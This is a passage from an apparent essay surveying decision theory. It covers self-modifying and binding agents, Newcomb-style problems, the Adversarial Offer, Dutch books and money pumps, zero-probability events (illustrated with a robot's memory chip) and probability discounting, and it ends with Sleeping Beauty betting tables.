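Only the loss from imperfect choices grows with time, and it grows because the agent discounts the future. A loss at step 1,001 counts for almost nothing at step 1, so an agent that tolerates an error of 0.001 at step 1 may accept a change that later leads to a loss of 23. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs or values, or with the wrong discount factor, doesn't deteriorate like this, because it chooses perfectly by its own standards and never makes a change that it considers harmful. But its loss can still be large. In the example, an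 agent with slightly wrong beliefs can lose 18% of what it could have had, starting from the first step.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. Their model also leaves out human operators who might correct the agent, and it keeps the agent separate from its environment. The agent is more like Alexei with an extra button for rewriting himself than like Emmy, who might alter herself by accident.

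### Whether the rule survives the change

Whether a follower of CDT still follows the theory when it binds itself to taking one box depends on what binding means, and Meacham distinguishes two possibilities. Binding could be an extra option that leads directly to the outcome of a plan, with no further choices along the way. An agent that takes this option has applied CDT correctly. Binding could also be a kind of willpower, where the agent still chooses when the time comes but always chooses as it planned. A perfect follower of CDT cannot have this willpower, because it would be choosing an option that CDT ranks lower.

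Deleting the code for taking both boxes seems to fit the first description. It is less clear whether installing a new general-purpose procedure does, since the altered agent still compares options, but by a different standard. Installing the procedure is rational by CDT's standard, but some of the choices that follow will not be.

Philosophers call a rule self-effacing if following it requires people to stop using it. Being self-effacing doesn't necessarily refute a rule. Someone whose only aim is to be happy may be happier if she doesn't think about happiness all the time, but her aim is still coherent. A causalist can likewise say that CDT evaluates each act correctly, including the act of becoming someone who will later choose badly. That reply works for Newcomb's problem when the agent can act before the scan, but it doesn't help the agent in retro blackmail, because CDT never permits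 that agent to change.

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argue that when agents *want* to bind themselves but can't, their losses don't come from a flaw in their decision rule. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another. She can eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden. In Meacham's version, the pieces add ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on to her utility, and expulsion lowers it by 10.

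Suppose Eve is sure that taking one piece won't affect what she does about the others. Taking each piece then makes her better off whatever else happens, since no single piece can turn a finite number into an infinite one. So she takes them all, and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 when she could have had almost 1. If she could bind herself to stopping after the first million pieces, she would avoid this loss. But the binding would have to be very secure. If she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, independently each time, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many.

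Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve's misfortune comes from her inability to bind herself, not from irrationality. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The same reasoning applies to every adviser, so none has made a mistake.

Meacham's Binding Principle says that if a theory gives a bad result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. He rejects it. An agent that can bind itself has more options and so faces a different problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't justify what the theory recommends in the original one. Omniscience would also protect an agent from many losses, but nobody defends a decision rule by pointing out that it works for omniscient agents. He accepts that a loss doesn't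 count against a rule if agents who can't bind themselves would suffer it under *every* rule. But cohesive decision theory lets Eve stop at a million pieces without binding herself. A causalist will answer that the next piece would still have done her good, and that a rule which permits her to refuse it is mistaken about that choice.

The Binding Principle protects CDT only partly. It excuses the sure loss in the Adversarial Offer, because a buyer that can bind itself on Monday avoids it. It doesn't excuse the expected loss, because a buyer that can't bind itself until after the prediction will commit to buying a box. Meacham also shows that the principle favours EDT in the old argument about who ends up richer. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent that can bind itself does well, whereas a CDT agent does badly whenever the predictor acted before the agent was born.

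An agent could satisfy its rule much more easily by rewriting its utility function so that every outcome has the same value. Any act would then maximise expected utility, and the agent could hand over all its money without breaking the rule. Whether this appeals to the agent depends on which utility function it uses to judge the change. If it scores each future by the values it will have in that future, it will favour making every outcome equally and maximally good. According to Tětek and colleagues, Tom Everitt and others proved in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent preserves its goals if it foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function. By that standard, a causal agent gains $979,000 by binding itself on Thursday, but would gain nothing by learning to enjoy being poor.

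## The case that some losses do not show a rule to be irrational

An agent that follows CDT and cannot commit itself early enough will lose money in some of these cases. A defender of CDT can accept this and still deny that the agent chose badly, because people can choose well and end up poor.

### Making the best of the situation

James Joyce defends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem by looking at the options each person had. Someone who took one box and found the million had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Someone who took both and left with $1,000 had a choice between $1,000 and nothing. The two-boxer is poorer because, as Lewis put it in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), "the riches were reserved for the irrational". But the two-boxer took the better of the available options, and the one-boxer did not.

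Schwarz, in a post also titled *Why ain'cha rich?*, compares the one-boxer's argument to advising people to fly first class because first-class passengers are rich. He thinks comparing the earnings of two groups is useful only if both face the same choice, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about when choices are the same. Schwarz treats choices as the same when everything outside the agent's control is the same, including the contents of the opaque box, and by that standard two-boxers always finish $1,000 ahead. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, groups people by what they know when they choose, which puts one-boxers ahead. Schwarz doubts that anyone can justify their way of grouping people without assuming their own decision theory.

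Lewis also thought the debate had reached a standoff. He wanted to show that a predictor could make irrationality pay whichever theory was true, so he imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave $1 million only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. Whether that choice is taking one box or both, people who make it can expect the million, and EDT would therefore recommend it. If EDT were indifferent, nobody would get the million, and taking both boxes would be better by $1,000, which EDT would have to prefer. The story contradicts itself in every case, so an evidentialist need not accept that a predictor can openly reward irrationality.

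Frank Arntzenius gave another example in which followers of EDT end up poorer. As Meacham describes it, someone must bet on one of two baseball teams in each of ten games.

| Bet | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Expected total for ten games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$7 |
| Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$7 |

Before each bet on a game between the Yankees and the Red Sox, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether the bet will win. A bet on the Red Sox pays more if it wins and costs less if it loses than a bet on the Yankees, so EDT always recommends the Red Sox. CDT ignores the announcement, because it has no effect on the game, and recommends the Yankees. Ahmed and Price, in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), object that the example is subtly incoherent.

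Joyce's defence is much weaker in the Adversarial Offer. Suppose the seller expects the buyer to take B1, so B1 is empty and B2 holds $3. With those contents fixed, buying B1 loses $1, declining costs nothing and buying B2 gains $2, so a buyer who takes B1 has made the worst choice. Schwarz's way of comparing people gives a similar result. If causal buyers take each box equally often, and the seller's only errors are mistaking one box for the other, then three quarters of the causal buyers who face these contents will take B1. The average loss over all of these causal buyers is $0.25, while people who decline when offered the same boxes lose nothing.

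The causalist can reply that someone whom the seller correctly expects to decline hasn't made the best of his situation either, since he turns down two full boxes and a $2 profit. That is true, but then everyone the seller predicts correctly fails Joyce's test, so the test gives no support to buying. The causalist can still say that the buyer chose the best option given his credences. But the dispute is about whether CDT uses those credences in the right way.

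*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) presents a debate between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The two-boxer ends up claiming that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, rather than the wealth they have. If creating wealth means adding to what one would have had otherwise, a two-boxer creates $1,000 every time. By the same measure, buyers in the Adversarial Offer destroy $0.25 on average compared with declining. The two-boxer's claim does not defend orthodox CDT, because she needs a new causalist theory to support it.

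### Different powers at different times

The version of the offer with an opt-out produces a sure loss, but only over two decisions. A causalist may reply that an agent's choices need not be consistent if it can influence different things at different times. Oesterheld and Conitzer reject this reply because the buyer's influence is the same on Monday and Tuesday. They add that philosophers often defend such inconsistencies by arguing that nobody could use them to make a Dutch book, but that the seller can do so here.

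A principle that Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* makes the complaint more precise. A plan is choosable if an agent that was sure to follow it could rationally settle on it in advance, and implementable if the agent could rationally take each step when the time came. One might expect a plan to be choosable exactly when it is implementable, provided the agent keeps the same basic desires, revises its beliefs in the standard way, and knows that it will choose rationally at every point.

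CDT violates this principle in both directions in the opt-out case:

- Paying the fee is implementable, because CDT recommends it on Monday. It isn't choosable, because doing nothing on either day is $0.20 better.
- Refusing the fee and then buying the better-looking box is choosable, because on Monday it looks like the best plan. It isn't implementable, because CDT tells the buyer to pay the fee.

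Oesterheld and Conitzer concede, however, that philosophers need a better account of what such sequences show.

### Judging one decision at a time

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that sequences of actions are the wrong thing to evaluate. He argues that an option has to be something you can do and believe you can do. For example, it makes no sense to say that you ought now to bring it about that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, however wonderful that would be. Your options must also depend only on your beliefs and desires. He concludes that your options are the decisions you can make at present. If you decide to leave a room and the door turns out to be locked, you were able to make that decision even though you could not have left.

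On Hedden's view, only individual decisions can be rational or irrational. A series of trades is neither, because nobody makes the whole series in a single moment. The buyer who pays the opt-out fee on Monday is responding sensibly to what he expects to do on Tuesday, and he isn't irrational just because he could have avoided any loss by refusing both offers. The same reply covers Demski's bets, which the agent buys before its decision and sells back during it, and the case of the academic and the dean. If the academic's circular preferences are irrational, it is not because he loses $60.

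This is a serious drawback for anyone who relies on money pumps to defend expected utility theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer remark that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch books, and that it would be odd to accept such arguments for that conclusion but no others. Hedden can avoid the charge of being selective because he rejects diachronic Dutch books in general and has a separate objection to the ordinary kind. However, his view gives no protection in the original Adversarial Offer, because that involves only one decision. It also protects an agent less often if the agent can bind itself, because a single decision on Monday can then settle what happens on both days.

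### Judging credences by the bets they lead to

Richard Pettigrew's objection applies even when all the bets happen at once. In *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, he considers Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. Joachim buys a bet from a bookie for £50 that pays £100 if the first claim is true, and sells the bookie a bet for £40 that pays £100 if the second is true. He loses £110 if Sarah is an astrophysicist but not an activist, and £10 otherwise.

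The argument against Joachim's credences assumes that they are linked to these bets, and Pettigrew asks how strong the link is. It can't be necessary, either by definition or by a law of nature. Credences also affect what people hope for, enjoy and plan, so a state of mind with all those effects could count as a credence even if it failed to produce a particular bet.

Suppose instead that the link between credences and bets is only very likely to hold. Someone might have a credence of 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 claims, exactly one of which must be true. If each credence has an independent 99% chance of producing the expected bet, the person will make all 1,000 bets about once in 23,000 trials. Pettigrew doubts that such a rare loss shows much about the credences. The fault might also lie in the link rather than in the credences. If falling in love usually led someone to eat mud for a week,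 eating the mud would be foolish, not falling in love.

The Dutch book argument undermines its own premise if that premise is that Joachim's credences rationally require him to bet, or at least permit him to. If the argument succeeds, his credences are irrational, and he should correct them before betting. The corrected credences would neither require nor permit both bets. The weakest version of the premise is that each credence gives him some reason to bet, which other considerations can outweigh. This is plausible but does little to show that his credences are irrational. Believing that a car is two years old gives you some reason to pay £5,000 for it, and believing that it has done 200,000 miles gives you some reason to sell it for £500. Acting on both reasons would cost you £4,500, but there is nothing wrong with having both beliefs.

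Pettigrew extends his objection to money pumps, where the doubtful link is between preferences and trades. The objection seems less effective against the Adversarial Offer, which tests a rule for making choices. CDT itself recommends the purchase, so the link between them does not depend on psychology. The argument from the offer also does not undermine itself if a rational buyer would decline, because CDT would then be giving bad advice, which is what its critics wanted to prove.

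### Punishing an agent for its rule

Some losses are not evidence about the quality of a rule. Suppose a being reads an agent's code and fines the agent $100 if it runs rule X. The agent then chooses between $10 and $20, and its choice has no effect on the fine.

| | Takes $20 | Takes $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs rule X | −$80 | −$90 |
| Runs any other rule | $20 | $10 |

If X recommends taking the $20 and a rival rule Y recommends taking the $10, the follower of X chooses better but ends up $90 poorer because the being fines followers of X $100. The being could just as easily fine followers of Y instead, which would leave followers of X richer, so a loss like this doesn't show which rule is better. An agent might avoid the fine by changing its rule beforehand, but that would not make X's advice about the $20 any worse.

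An argument against X based on such a case has no settled name, but "curse argument" is a convenient label because X's followers suffer whatever they do. The label is unrelated to the optimiser's curse, which is the tendency for the option with the highest estimated value to turn out worse than estimated.

Schwarz gives one such case, a dinner at which people who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a rule of taking whichever action comes first in the alphabet, which does very well if a predictor rewards only people who use it. *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification* defines a broader class of problems, in which someone can see inside an agent and rewards it for its values or ways of thinking. In its example, a mother offers to pay for lunch if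 the agent changes itself to be repulsed by eating animals.

### A losing case for every rule

The being in these examples looks at the agent's rule. Skalse (2021) shows in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* that we can't rank rules just by excluding such cases and considering only those in which payoffs depend solely on what the agent does.

An agent must take one of two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box is empty if rule X permits taking it and contains $2,000 otherwise. The agent knows all this.

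| What X permits | Opaque box | Follower of X gets | Follower of another rule can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the first two rows, a rule that recommends the opposite of X does $1,000 better. In the last row, a rule that always recommends the transparent box never does worse than X and may do better. Adding an exception to X doesn't help, because the result is a new rule, and someone can fill the opaque box according to that rule instead.

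Whoever sets this up only needs to work out what X recommends, without examining the agent or predicting its choice. The opaque box therefore has the same contents for everyone, so Joyce cannot say that the richer agents had better options.

The case requires that the agent not know X's verdict too early. Suppose X is EDT. If the agent is certain that EDT forbids taking the opaque box, it is also certain that the box contains $2,000, so EDT recommends taking it. If the agent is certain that EDT permits taking the box, it is also certain that the box is empty, so EDT forbids taking it. The same contradiction arose with Lewis's predictor. An agent that knows it follows EDT but hasn't worked out the verdict can still face this choice. It will treat taking the opaque box as evidence that EDT permits this and that the box is empty, so it will take the $1,000 instead.

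Skalse considers the reply that followers of different rules face different problems even though the boxes are the same. If they know which rule they follow, they have different credences about the contents given each choice. One could restrict comparisons of rules to agents that assign the same probability to everything. But this would also rule out comparisons in some versions of Newcomb's problem. A follower of CDT and a follower of EDT who can each predict their own choice will have different beliefs about the opaque box before choosing.

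Another reply is that X is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. Skalse finds this plausible but notes that the agent that took the $2,000 doesn't seem to have made a mistake either. The rational choice would then, awkwardly, have to depend on which theory the agent already follows.

### Telling a curse from exploitation

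Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Skalse's argument and agree that no rule can do best everywhere. They therefore ask whether the agent loses money when it could have opted out and lost nothing. The agent that pays the $100 fine could not have done so. A follower of X in Skalse's problem gains less than someone else but never loses anything. The baseball bettor loses money under EDT only because he has to bet. If he could sit out a game, under EDT he would do so whenever he heard that his bet would lose.

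Some rules pass this test. Suppose someone tries to turn Skalse's problem into exploitation by charging $1 for a box, putting $3 in it only if X forbids buying it, and letting the agent decline. If a rule recommends declining, its followers miss a $2 profit but lose nothing. The test is easy to pass, though, since an agent that refused every offer would always pass.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also have a practical reason to focus on voluntary losses. Even someone who thinks one-boxing is right might keep using CDT, because nobody is likely to offer them a million dollars on these terms. But if an agent using CDT will hand over money, other people have an incentive to create situations where it does.

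*Functional Decision Theory* proposes a different test, by which a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. The $100 fine is unfair by this standard, and so is a prize for people who would take both boxes in some *other* problem. Yudkowsky and Soares count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons. A causalist can object that the money depends on the prediction as well as the action, since someone who takes one box gets nothing if the predictor wrongly expected them to take both.

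Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no precise definition of fairness. If someone keeps a copy of an agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, the original agent will always lose, even though the punishment depends only on what people do. Skalse's problem has a similar structure. It meets the informal standard of fairness, and it can defeat any rule, including functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares recommend.

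Demski faced the same difficulty when he tried to derive the laws of probability and expected utility from a broad class of Dutch books. In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, a bookie gives the agent something to hold and then offers it trades, which it may refuse. To define when the agent should regret the outcome, Demski compared its result with what it would have had by keeping its starting position. To count as a Dutch book, a scheme must never leave the agent better off than that, and must sometimes leave it worse off. He rejected the more natural definition, that an agent should regret the outcome if one with different preferences would have done better against the same bookie, because a bookie could then reward irrational preferences and every agent would count as exploitable. Demski was not entirely happy with his definition, and wondered whether slightly different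 choices would have led to a different decision theory.

| Case | Can the agent avoid any loss? | Does a follower of the rule lose money? | What the payoff depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 fine | No | Yes | The rule, and the sum chosen |
| Skalse's boxes | Yes | No | The box chosen |
| Newcomb's problem, under CDT | Yes | No | The choice and a prediction of it |
| Adversarial Offer, under CDT | Yes | Yes, on average | The choice and a prediction of it |

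Demski's definition excludes the first three cases. It also excludes the original Adversarial Offer, because the buyer sometimes makes $2, but it includes the version with the opt-out, where the buyer pays $0.20 for certain. The walk-away test is less strict because it can count an expected loss. It can also count against EDT, since the trading system that receives the researcher's letter pays her $100 million when it could have refused.

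A causalist who thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair because of the prediction can say the same about the Adversarial Offer. But the buyer can decline the offer and keep all its money. If the seller's predictions make the offer unfair, that is a good reason to decline, yet CDT still recommends buying a box.

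## Whether events of probability zero may be treated as impossible

An agent that gives an event probability zero expects to lose nothing by promising to pay money if the event happens. Demski's definition counts some of these promises as Dutch books, even though the agent may lose nothing. Whether the possible loss counts against the agent depends on whether it may treat an event of probability zero as impossible.

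A warehouse robot might have a model of itself that leaves out faults in its memory chip. In the model, the chip always returns whatever the robot wrote to it, so the robot assigns probability zero to a fault. Real chips do fail, for example when a stray particle of radiation changes what they store. Such a fault is logically possible, unlike a chip that is both faulty and not faulty. The laws of probability require the robot to assign zero to the contradiction but only permit it to assign zero to the fault. The robot's credences are therefore coherent, and by Kemeny and Lehman's theorem no finite set of bets at its odds guarantees it a loss.

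It isn't always easy to say what counts as impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some versions of the laws of probability require certainty only about the tautologies of propositional logic, while others extend this to all logical truths or all necessary truths. "If this chip is faulty, then something is faulty" is not a tautology of propositional logic, but anyone who bet against it would be sure to lose. Also, no mechanical procedure can determine whether an arbitrary sentence is a logical truth. A robot with limited computing power can't be expected to give probability zero to every contradiction, so non-dogmatism requires only that it reserve zero for what logic has already ruled out.

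### A ticket given away for nothing

Suppose the robot holds a ticket that pays $1 if its chip is faulty. It values the ticket at $0, so it has no objection to giving the ticket to a bookie who asks.

| | Robot keeps the ticket | Robot gives it away | Effect of giving it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip faulty | $1 | $0 | −$1 |
| Chip sound | $0 | $0 | $0 |

This is a weak Dutch book, since the robot can lose but can't gain. The bookie can't turn it into an ordinary one by charging a cent for taking the ticket away, because the robot would see that as losing a cent for certain and refuse.

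The robot would give away a million-dollar ticket just as readily. It would also accept one cent to promise to pay $1 million if the chip is faulty. That trade isn't even a weak Dutch book, because the robot keeps the cent if the chip is sound, but the robot's owner would have more reason to worry about it.

### From the ticket to non-dogmatism

Abner Shimony argued in 1955 that a rational agent should avoid weak Dutch books as well as ordinary ones. Philosophers call this stronger standard strict coherence, and Kemeny studied it in the same year. With finitely many possible states, an agent meets it exactly when it gives each state a positive probability. If some state has probability zero, the bookie can ask for the ticket on it for free. If none does, any set of bets at the agent's own fair prices has an expected value of zero. A weak Dutch book would have a negative expected value, since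 it loses in some state with positive probability and gains in none, so no such set of bets can exist.

Robert Stalnaker took up the requirement in 1970, and Demski later derived it together with the rest of probability theory. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* proves that an agent with no generalised Dutch book against it must satisfy four laws:

- No probability is negative.
- Tautologies have probability 1.
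- The probabilities of incompatible claims add up.
- Every claim other than a contradiction has a probability above zero.

In the proofs of the first three laws, the agent loses something however the bets turn out. The proof of non-dogmatism uses the free ticket, where the agent loses a dollar in one case and nothing in the other. If Demski had required strict regret in every outcome, the first three laws would still follow, but non-dogmatism would not. The free-ticket proof also works only if the robot hands over a ticket it is indifferent about. Demski lets the bookie choose whenever the agent is indifferent, because an agent that escapes only by a lucky choice shouldn't count as safe.

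A defender of the robot can say that the robot has nothing to regret, since it is certain that the bad case won't arise. Someone who sells two tickets at incoherent prices can discover the loss by adding up the payoffs, but when the robot adds up its payoffs, it gives the only bad one no weight. But the robot can also see, without thinking a fault likely, that keeping the ticket is at least as good in both cases and better in one.

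The robot could therefore keep its probability of zero and use dominance to break ties, preferring an option that is better in some possible state and worse in none. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that standard versions of expected utility theory violate dominance when a possible state has probability zero. Breaking ties this way lets the robot keep the ticket, but it violates Continuity, one of the axioms from which expected utility theory follows. Suppose the robot prefers $100 plus the ticket to $100 alone, and prefers $100 to nothing. Continuity requires that it still prefer the package to $100 alone when there is some small enough chance of receiving nothing instead of the package. But any such chance brings the expected value below $100, so there is no tie to break and the robot prefers $100 alone.

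### More outcomes than positive probabilities

Strict coherence cannot be satisfied when there are uncountably many possible outcomes, such as the exact points on a line where a dart could land. Fewer than ten points can have a probability above one tenth, fewer than a hundred above one hundredth, and so on. Every point with positive probability belongs to one of these finite sets, so there are only countably many such points. All the others must have probability zero, although the dart could land on any of them.

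Alan Hájek has raised this objection against the idea that rationality requires non-dogmatism. The objection seems weaker for an agent like the robot, which has a finite memory and can distinguish only finitely many landing places. A fault in its chip is also a single event that a designer could add to the model. The dart example shows that assigning probability zero isn't always a mistake, but it doesn't justify assigning zero to the chip fault.

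A defender of the general requirement can introduce infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Demski's theorem allows agents to have nonstandard probabilities, which can be infinitesimal, and its proofs use amounts of money that can be infinitesimal too. A robot that gives a fault an infinitesimal probability values the ticket at an infinitesimal sum, so it won't give the ticket away.

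With real money, however, the robot hardly behaves differently. It would sell the ticket for a billionth of a cent, and it would still take one cent in return for a promise to pay $1 million. Its evidence also gives it no reason to choose one infinitesimal over another half its size. Hájek argues that the original problem also returns, because for any fixed set of probability values one can describe a set of outcomes too large for it.

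Timothy Williamson found a difficulty that doesn't depend on the number of outcomes. Someone tosses a fair coin every second forever. The probability that every toss lands heads is half the probability that every toss from the second onwards lands heads, because the first toss must land heads too. But the two runs differ only in when they start, so their probabilities should be equal. If they are, both must be zero, because no other number, not even an infinitesimal, equals half of itself. One possible reply is that the runs are not equally probable, because one contains an extra toss.

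### When the event happens

A probability of zero is hard to revise. Suppose the robot has a warning lamp that lights in 99% of checks when the chip is faulty and in 0.1% of checks when it is sound. Errors are independent across checks. The lamp lights three times in a row.

| Initial probability of a fault | After one warning | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 49.5% | 99.9% |
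| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that initially gives the event a probability of one in a million is almost convinced after the third warning. If the initial probability is zero, the robot attributes every warning to the lamp, because zero multiplied by the strength of the evidence is still zero.

Then the robot reads back a number from the chip, compares it with a paper copy, and finds that it isn't the number it wrote. Its model gives this outcome a probability of zero. To work out how likely its brakes are to fail, the robot should divide the probability of both a fault and brake failure by the probability of a fault. Both probabilities are zero, and zero divided by zero has no value. Depending on how the programmers wrote the code, the program may stop with an error or carry on with a special value that stands for "not a number", and neither result helps the robot decide whether to keep driving.

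A diachronic Dutch book does not rule out bad ways of responding to an event of probability zero. In Lewis's case of the fog and the late ship, the agent's loss of ten cents was the 0.2 error in its planned credence multiplied by the 0.5 probability of fog. If fog had a probability of 1%, the same bets would cost the agent a fifth of a cent, and if it had probability zero, they would cost nothing. The bets in *Dutch-Booking CDT* likewise cost the agent nothing when they concern an action with probability zero.

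So before the fault, the robot could plan to conclude from it that the brakes are perfect, or that they are useless, and no bookie could turn either plan into a sure loss. Its new credences would still have to be coherent. If it gave probability 0.6 both to the brakes failing and to their working, it would lose twenty cents on a pair of tickets, as the agent with the rain tickets did. But ordinary coherence doesn't require any particular relation between its bets after the fault and its beliefs before it.

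Some philosophers restore the connection by taking conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Karl Popper gave axioms for this, and Stalnaker used a similar system in his 1970 paper. The robot could then assign brake failure a probability of 0.9 given a faulty chip, even though it assigns the fault itself a probability of zero. When the fault occurs, the robot's credence in brake failure becomes 0.9.

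Betting arguments can test such conditional credences, but only with bets that the bookie calls off if there is no fault. Suppose the robot gives 0.6 to brake failure given a fault and 0.6 to working brakes given a fault. The bookie sells it a $1 ticket on each for $0.60 and promises a refund if the chip is sound. The robot loses $0.20 if there is a fault and nothing otherwise, which is again a weak Dutch book. If the robot's certainty that there would be no fault excuses it for giving away its ticket, that certainty also excuses these incoherent plans for what to believe if there is one. This seems the best reason to take weak losses seriously, since an embedded agent needs its plans most when its model of itself has failed.

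### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

An agent may also know that an event is possible and give it a small positive probability, but act as if that probability were zero. Some philosophers recommend this because expected utility theory otherwise seems to require agents to accept absurd offers. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the promised reward is large enough, paying still has the higher expected utility. Bradley Monton argues that agents ought to discount very small probabilities to zero, while Nicholas Smith holds only that they are permitted to.

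Ignoring small risks is dangerous because they add up. Suppose a robot ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000. A self-test before each trip costs one cent in lost time, and skipping it creates a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that destroys $100,000 of stock. The expected loss from skipping a test is ten cents, but the robot counts it as zero and skips the test. After 1,000 trips it has saved $10 and run a risk of about 1 in 1,000, for an expected loss of about $100. It would have refused to skip all 1,000 tests if asked at the start, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 is too large for it to ignore. This isn't a Dutch book, since the robot usually ends up $10 ahead. But a firm with 1,000 such robots would save $10,000 on tests and could expect to lose about $100,000 in accidents.

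Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem of this kind, and Smith and Monton replied that an agent should judge relevantly similar choices together. The robot would then consider the 1,000 tests as a group and carry them out. This works if the robot knows roughly how many trips it will make and which risks to group together. Once risks are grouped, a machine with a long working life may have hardly any routine risks small enough to ignore, though it could still ignore a stranger's one-off promise.

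Kosonen shows that judging similar choices together doesn't prevent another kind of exploitation. Suppose the agent ignores probabilities below 1%, an unrealistically high threshold that keeps the figures simple. A 1% chance of $10,000 is worth $100 to the agent, while a 0.9999% chance is worth nothing. It would pay $90 to raise the smaller chance to 1%, although the increase is worth only one cent on average. Kosonen doesn't think this is decisive, because the agent gets something for its money. Replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual reduction would lower the price, but a larger prize can raise it again. People who never discount small probabilities and whose utilities have no upper limit are in a similar position, since Pascal's mugger can make them accept an almost certain loss.

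In another money pump, the agent pays for something it already has. Suppose an event with a 1.5% chance of occurring would entitle the agent to $10. If it occurs, a trader will offer to exchange the $10 for a coin toss that pays $100 on heads. The agent would accept, since the toss is worth $50. But before the event, the agent has only a 0.75% chance of winning the $100 this way, which it rounds to zero.

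| Prospect, seen in advance | Value after rounding |
|---|---|
| 1.5% chance of $10 | $0.15 |
| 1.5% chance of a coin toss for $100 | $0 |
| 1.5% chance of $10, after paying a $0.05 fee | $0.10 |

Before anyone knows whether the event will occur, the trader offers to cancel the later exchange for five cents. The agent foresees that it would accept the exchange, which it now regards as worthless, so it pays. It could have refused both offers and kept its 1.5% chance of $10 without paying anything. The five-cent payment resembles the dean's upfront fee. The agent makes it because rounding violates the Independence axiom, under which mixing two prospects with the same third prospect should never reverse a preference between them.

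An agent that ignored its future choices wouldn't pay the fee. But Kosonen reverses the order of the trades to exploit this agent too. The agent starts with the 1.5% chance of the coin toss, pays five cents to exchange it for the 1.5% chance of $10, and then exchanges the $10 for the toss if the event occurs, so it has paid to end up with the prospect it started with.

A resolute agent could plan to keep the $10 and stick to the plan. Kosonen answers with a case where sticking to the plan would be terrible. There is a 2% chance that the agent will face a gamble with a 49% chance of disaster and a 51% chance of winning a penny. Otherwise it receives the penny. The probability of disaster is 0.98% in advance, so the agent ignores it and considers only the penny. It therefore prefers this prospect to an arrangement that would replace the gamble with nothing. To avoid paying for its change of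 mind, it would have to go through with the gamble when the time came, and accept a 49% chance of disaster for a penny.

In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) also finds that a policy of avoiding choices that could lead to unacceptable final outcomes doesn't help in its original form, because its designers meant it for money pumps without chance events. Kosonen concludes that the money pump for Independence greatly weakens the case for discounting, and adds that much of the discussion applies to other theories that violate Independence. As with the academic and the dean, someone who thinks only single decisions can be irrational will not accept that the five-cent fee shows a fault. The 1,000 skipped tests are harder to dismiss, because each decision has an expected loss by itself.

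### Giving weight to outcomes known to be impossible

An agent can also give too much weight to outcomes of probability zero. Theodore Korzukhin criticizes CDT for this in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, which traces the causal reasoner's losses in Sleeping Beauty to outcomes she knows to be impossible. In the standard version, Beauty wakes only on Monday if the coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. Halfers keep her credence in heads at one half because she learns nothing new on waking, while thirders lower it to one third because, over many repetitions, only a third of wakings follow heads.

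Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, sets out two Dutch books for this case, by Christopher Hitchcock and Rachael Briggs. Both bookies offer one bet on Sunday and another at every waking, so they don't need to know what day it is. With a small bonus built into each bet to make it attractive, here $1, the payoffs are as follows:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock, Sunday | −$13 | +$16 |
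| Hitchcock, each waking | +$11 | −$9 |
| **Total** | **−$2** | **−$2** |
| Briggs, Sunday | +$17 | −$14 |
| Briggs, each waking | −$19 | +$6 |
| **Total** | **−$2** | **−$2** |

On Sunday everyone gives heads a probability of one half, so each Sunday bet is worth $1.50. What Beauty does when she wakes depends on her credence and her decision theory. Under CDT, she considers only the bet she is being offered. Under EDT, she takes accepting now as evidence that she accepts at any other waking too, so she counts the payoff from tails twice.

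| Beauty's theory and credence in heads | Value of Hitchcock's waking bet | Value of Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, one half | +$1.00 | −$6.50 |
| CDT, one third | −$2.33 | −$2.33 |
| EDT, one half | −$3.50 | −$3.50 |
| EDT, one third | −$8.33 | +$1.67 |

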